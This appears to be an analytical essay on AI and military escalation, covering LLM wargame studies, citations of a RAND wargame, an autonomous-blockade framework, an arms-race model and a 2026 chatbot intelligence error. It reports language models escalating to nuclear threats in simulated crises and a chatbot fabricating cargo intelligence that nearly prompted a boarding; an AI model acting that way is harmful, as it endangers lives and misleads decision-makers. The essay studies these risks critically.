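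League and Dawson got a different result from AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only in the third version, after the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

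League and Dawson suggest that the goal of a game, rather than a model's general disposition, may cause the escalation. Payne's games had winners and losers, which fits this explanation. Panda and Reddie instead emphasise the text models are trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war after limited nuclear use.

Goals are probably only part of the explanation, and the choice of model seems to matter too. In one of Payne's scenarios, a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns. Payne ran few games of each kind, however.

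League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version. Their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. Either that freedom or the lack of an assigned goal might explain the initial restraint. League and Dawson propose running one version of one model a few hundred times in the same scenario, while changing the goals and the way players choose their moves.

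## How the study is used in debates about an AI arms race

Later writers have used the RAND study to support quite different advice, and some have stated its findings more firmly than RAND did.

### How later works cite the study

RAND writes in its summary that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to" inadvertent escalation in the wargame, but that widespread AI and autonomous systems "could lead to" it in general. Leaving out the "could" overstates the finding, because it treats the outcome of one wargame as a general rule about the technology.

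In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve captain, writes that "recent wargames have demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than humans do and are therefore more prone to unpredictable decisions. The only source Sacks cites for this claim is the RAND study, which describes one wargame.

RAND says only that machines "will likely be worse" at understanding such signals, and lists this among its implications for deterrence rather than its insights from the game. The page numbers also suggest that the claim does not come from the game, since Sacks cites page 66 and Fukuda cites pages 39 to 58 for the game. In Fukuda's account of the moves, the clearest misunderstanding was by people, who failed to understand a blockade that a machine had directed.

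Sacks cites the study more faithfully in two other places. One citation supports the point that switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, and the other supports a call for research on how mixed manned and unmanned forces affect escalation.

Fukuda takes the most from the study, including its classification of machines and the whole course of its wargame. Fukuda warns that wargames depend on their participants, so a real conflict might not develop in the same way, but later in the article calls a lesson about military initiative the game's "unavoidable conclusion". Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* uses the study for the narrower point that uncertainty about a machine's abilities can either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

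Some warnings about AI and inadvertent escalation draw on work other than the RAND study. Johnson's 2021 article builds on a framework that the political scientist Barry Posen published in 1991, long before the RAND game. Agreement between the two lines of work gives the warnings some support, but Posen's framework concerns the causes of escalation in general, so it can't confirm what happened in the game.

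### Sacks's autonomous blockade

Sacks develops the idea of signalling with autonomy settings into a framework. In one scenario, a country sets up a naval blockade with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, and a rival's crewed ships approach. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the blockading country has convinced its rival that they will fire.

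| | Rival has received the signal | Rival has not received the signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what will happen | Single-side uncertainty: only the defender knows |
| **Weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: the rival wrongly believes the weapons are reliable | Brinkmanship: neither side knows |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable arrangement. The bluff deters a rival only until the rival begins to doubt it, and may then tempt the rival to attack. Sacks therefore recommends testing autonomous weapons openly, so that opponents can see how reliable they are. Armed forces have a reason to refuse, since a rival watching the tests could also learn how to defeat the weapons.

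Even when autonomous weapons work, it is hard to convince an opponent that they will fire. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship crossing the blockade line. In theory, this makes Moscow responsible for starting a war. But Moscow might think the Americans were bluffing, and the weapons might fire by accident.

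A tripwire also depends on the rival crossing the line only on purpose. A captain who strays over it, or who approaches to negotiate, would trigger the same response. Predictable weapons may therefore cause an accidental attack even if they deter deliberate ones.

### RAND's advice and Fukuda's lesson

RAND warns that planning and development have not kept pace with the risk of escalation from AI systems, and wants planners to consider that risk before the systems are used in a conflict. It recommends more work on deterrence theory and more wargames at the operational and strategic levels. It also recommends separate assessments of how new systems and new operating concepts (plans for how forces will fight) could lead to escalation.

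It makes sense to assess a machine separately from the plan for using it, because the same machine can be more or less dangerous depending on how commanders use it. An unmanned aircraft might pass its own assessment but still cause escalation if the plan sends it alone over contested waters, where an opponent may feel free to shoot it down.

RAND's recommendations imply some restraint, because an assessment is useful only if a bad result can change or stop a programme. They do not include a ban or a pause.

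Fukuda draws a more competitive lesson, that the allies lost the initiative because their approach was less escalatory. Fukuda adds that RAND considers this trade-off important for the two allies when they decide how to keep humans in the loop.

The game gives little support to the conclusion that caution loses wars, though a defence ministry could easily draw it. The scenario began with China announcing that it would impose its will on the region, so China's players had the more active role before anyone made a decision about AI. The allies were not simply passive either, since the United States carried out the first attack, against the Chinese carrier's network, and the allies chose to sink the submarine.

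The initiative also gained China little for most of the game. Its blockade failed, and it declared victory only after the allied fleets withdrew, while the Americans were considering attacks on China's carriers. China's apparent advantage came partly from its willingness to attack unmanned targets, and a government could do that with human commanders and slow machines. To find out whether delegating decisions to AI gives a side the initiative, researchers would have to replay the game with China using the cautious arrangement and the allies using the fast one.

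### Why each side fears being slower

Fukuda's lesson and RAND's warning can both be true. Fast machines may make war more likely, but a country without them may fare worse if war comes, so it may have reason to adopt them despite the risk.

A simple model shows when two rivals would race to automate their decisions. Suppose each can keep people in its decisions (cautious) or hand those decisions to fast machines (fast). Each values the outcome at 3 if both are cautious and at 1 if both are fast. A cautious country facing a fast one gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and whether a race results depends on what a country gains by being the only fast one.

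Suppose a country gets 4 if it alone chooses speed, 3 if neither country does, 1 if both do, and less than 1 if only its rival does. Each country then does better by choosing speed whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival would not solve it.

If the greater risk of an unwanted war reduces the value of being the only fast country to 2, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to be cautious. If that probability is *p*, caution is worth 3*p* on average and speed is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so caution is better when *p* is greater than one half. Two governments that would both prefer caution can still end up in a race if each thinks the other is probably choosing speed.

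Being the only fast country looks more valuable under Fukuda's reading of the game and less valuable in light of RAND's warning. Governments also struggle to estimate *p* because they cannot easily see how much a rival has delegated to machines. Fukuda expects arms control to be much harder than for nuclear weapons, since many autonomous systems use civilian technology or consist only of software. UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover only a small part of what armed forces will use.

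Johnson gives a reason to think that governments will misjudge their rivals' military AI. Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections of US budgets and development. A country can therefore race against a rival it overestimates. Johnson, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, identifies the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind such arms-race spirals.

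RAND's summary attributes the risk of inadvertent escalation to speed, the gap between machine and human understanding, many countries' willingness to use autonomous systems, their relative inexperience with them, and the systems' continued development. An arms race would make the last three worse, because countries would deploy more systems sooner, with less time to learn how they behave.

American policy in 2026 emphasises speed. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy for an "AI-first" military. Soon afterwards, in a speech at a SpaceX site, he urged the armed forces to "accelerate like hell", the Lowy Institute reports. On paper, the Pentagon has kept principles that require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but their effect depends on whether anyone will delay a system that fails to meet them.

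### Lonergan's doubts about AI and deterrence

Erica Lonergan of Columbia University, who wrote the Perry World House essay on AI and deterrence, sees a great deal of hype in this debate, especially among technologists. Her example is an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could make a disarming preventive strike possible. They propose a strategy of "mutually-assured AI malfunction" in response. Lonergan contrasts their argument with Edward Geist's view that AI may make military deception more effective. If so, neither side could be confident of finding and destroying the other's nuclear weapons, and nuclear deterrence would hold.

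Lonergan's essay does not mention the RAND study, which made no claims about superintelligence, but her broader point applies to how people use the study. She argues that AI resembles electricity more than a nuclear weapon because it is built into many other capabilities, and each use may affect deterrence differently. A claim such as "AI leads to escalation" is therefore too general to test.

Autonomy may make a threat more believable, since a leader cannot easily call off a machine's response. For the same reason, it may weaken reassurance, because an opponent needs to believe it won't be attacked if it gives way. Lonergan makes a similar argument about speed, that an opponent may keep fighting because it doubts anyone could stop the machine if it gave in. The usual account focuses instead on a machine that acts faster than its own commanders can control.

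Lonergan also doubts that threats could stop countries from developing advanced military AI. Nobody can say exactly which capability to forbid, and if governments expect an enormous advantage from it, few threats will outweigh that advantage. Deterring particular uses in particular situations seems more feasible to her, as it has been with cyberattacks.

Agreements have been easiest to reach on narrow questions. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The statement covers none of the weapons in RAND's game, which was entirely conventional. Lonergan notes that the two countries have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. Johnson suggests further steps, including a ban on attacks against nuclear command systems and confidence-building measures that cover disinformation and deepfakes.

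### The Chinese ship in 2026

In September 2026 CNN reported that a mistake involving AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

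According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up the result in the usual format for military intelligence, which apparently made the claim look more reliable than it was.

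Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and halted the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Its account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment.

One of those people said the episode "almost started a war". The technology site Slashdot soon presented that judgement as fact too, under the headline *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Boarding the ship would have been dangerous, but China might have limited its response to a protest.

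The incident has little to do with machine speed in RAND's sense. No autonomous weapon took part, and people had enough time to check the report and stop. The incident also did not involve a machine misreading a deterrence signal, since the error concerned cargo and the ship was not trying to communicate anything.

The closest match is Fukuda's concern about people who follow a machine's advice without knowing the basis for it. Here the problem went further, because officers reading a conventional-looking report may not have known that a chatbot had contributed to it, so they had no particular reason to question how it had reached its conclusion.

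The boarding would also have been hard to classify. "Accidental escalation" fits poorly because people with the authority to order the boarding would have done so deliberately, even though their reason was mistaken. It would have been inadvertent escalation only if the Americans had not expected China to see it as crossing a line. If they had expected that and gone ahead because they believed nuclear components were aboard, it would have been deliberate escalation based on false information.

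News accounts also differ on who made the mistake. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the analyst misidentified the cargo, while *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the error to the chatbot. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the chatbot produced the false claim and the analyst passed it on.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) considers the case a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and overlook problems they have not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment without seeing where the data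 came from.

The near miss shows that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if everyone in the loop relies on the same false report. The people who stopped the boarding succeeded because they checked the underlying intelligence. But one near miss cannot show that AI makes intelligence worse overall. Automation can reduce total errors, as Keating acknowledges, and nobody reports the mistakes a chatbot helped an analyst avoid.

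Competition makes that kind of checking harder to protect. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI because it might one day have to fight China, according to the CNN report. But CNN also found, according to Schuler, that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. RAND advises assessing new systems for their escalatory potential, which would help here only if planners assessed analysts' chatbots as well as weapons.
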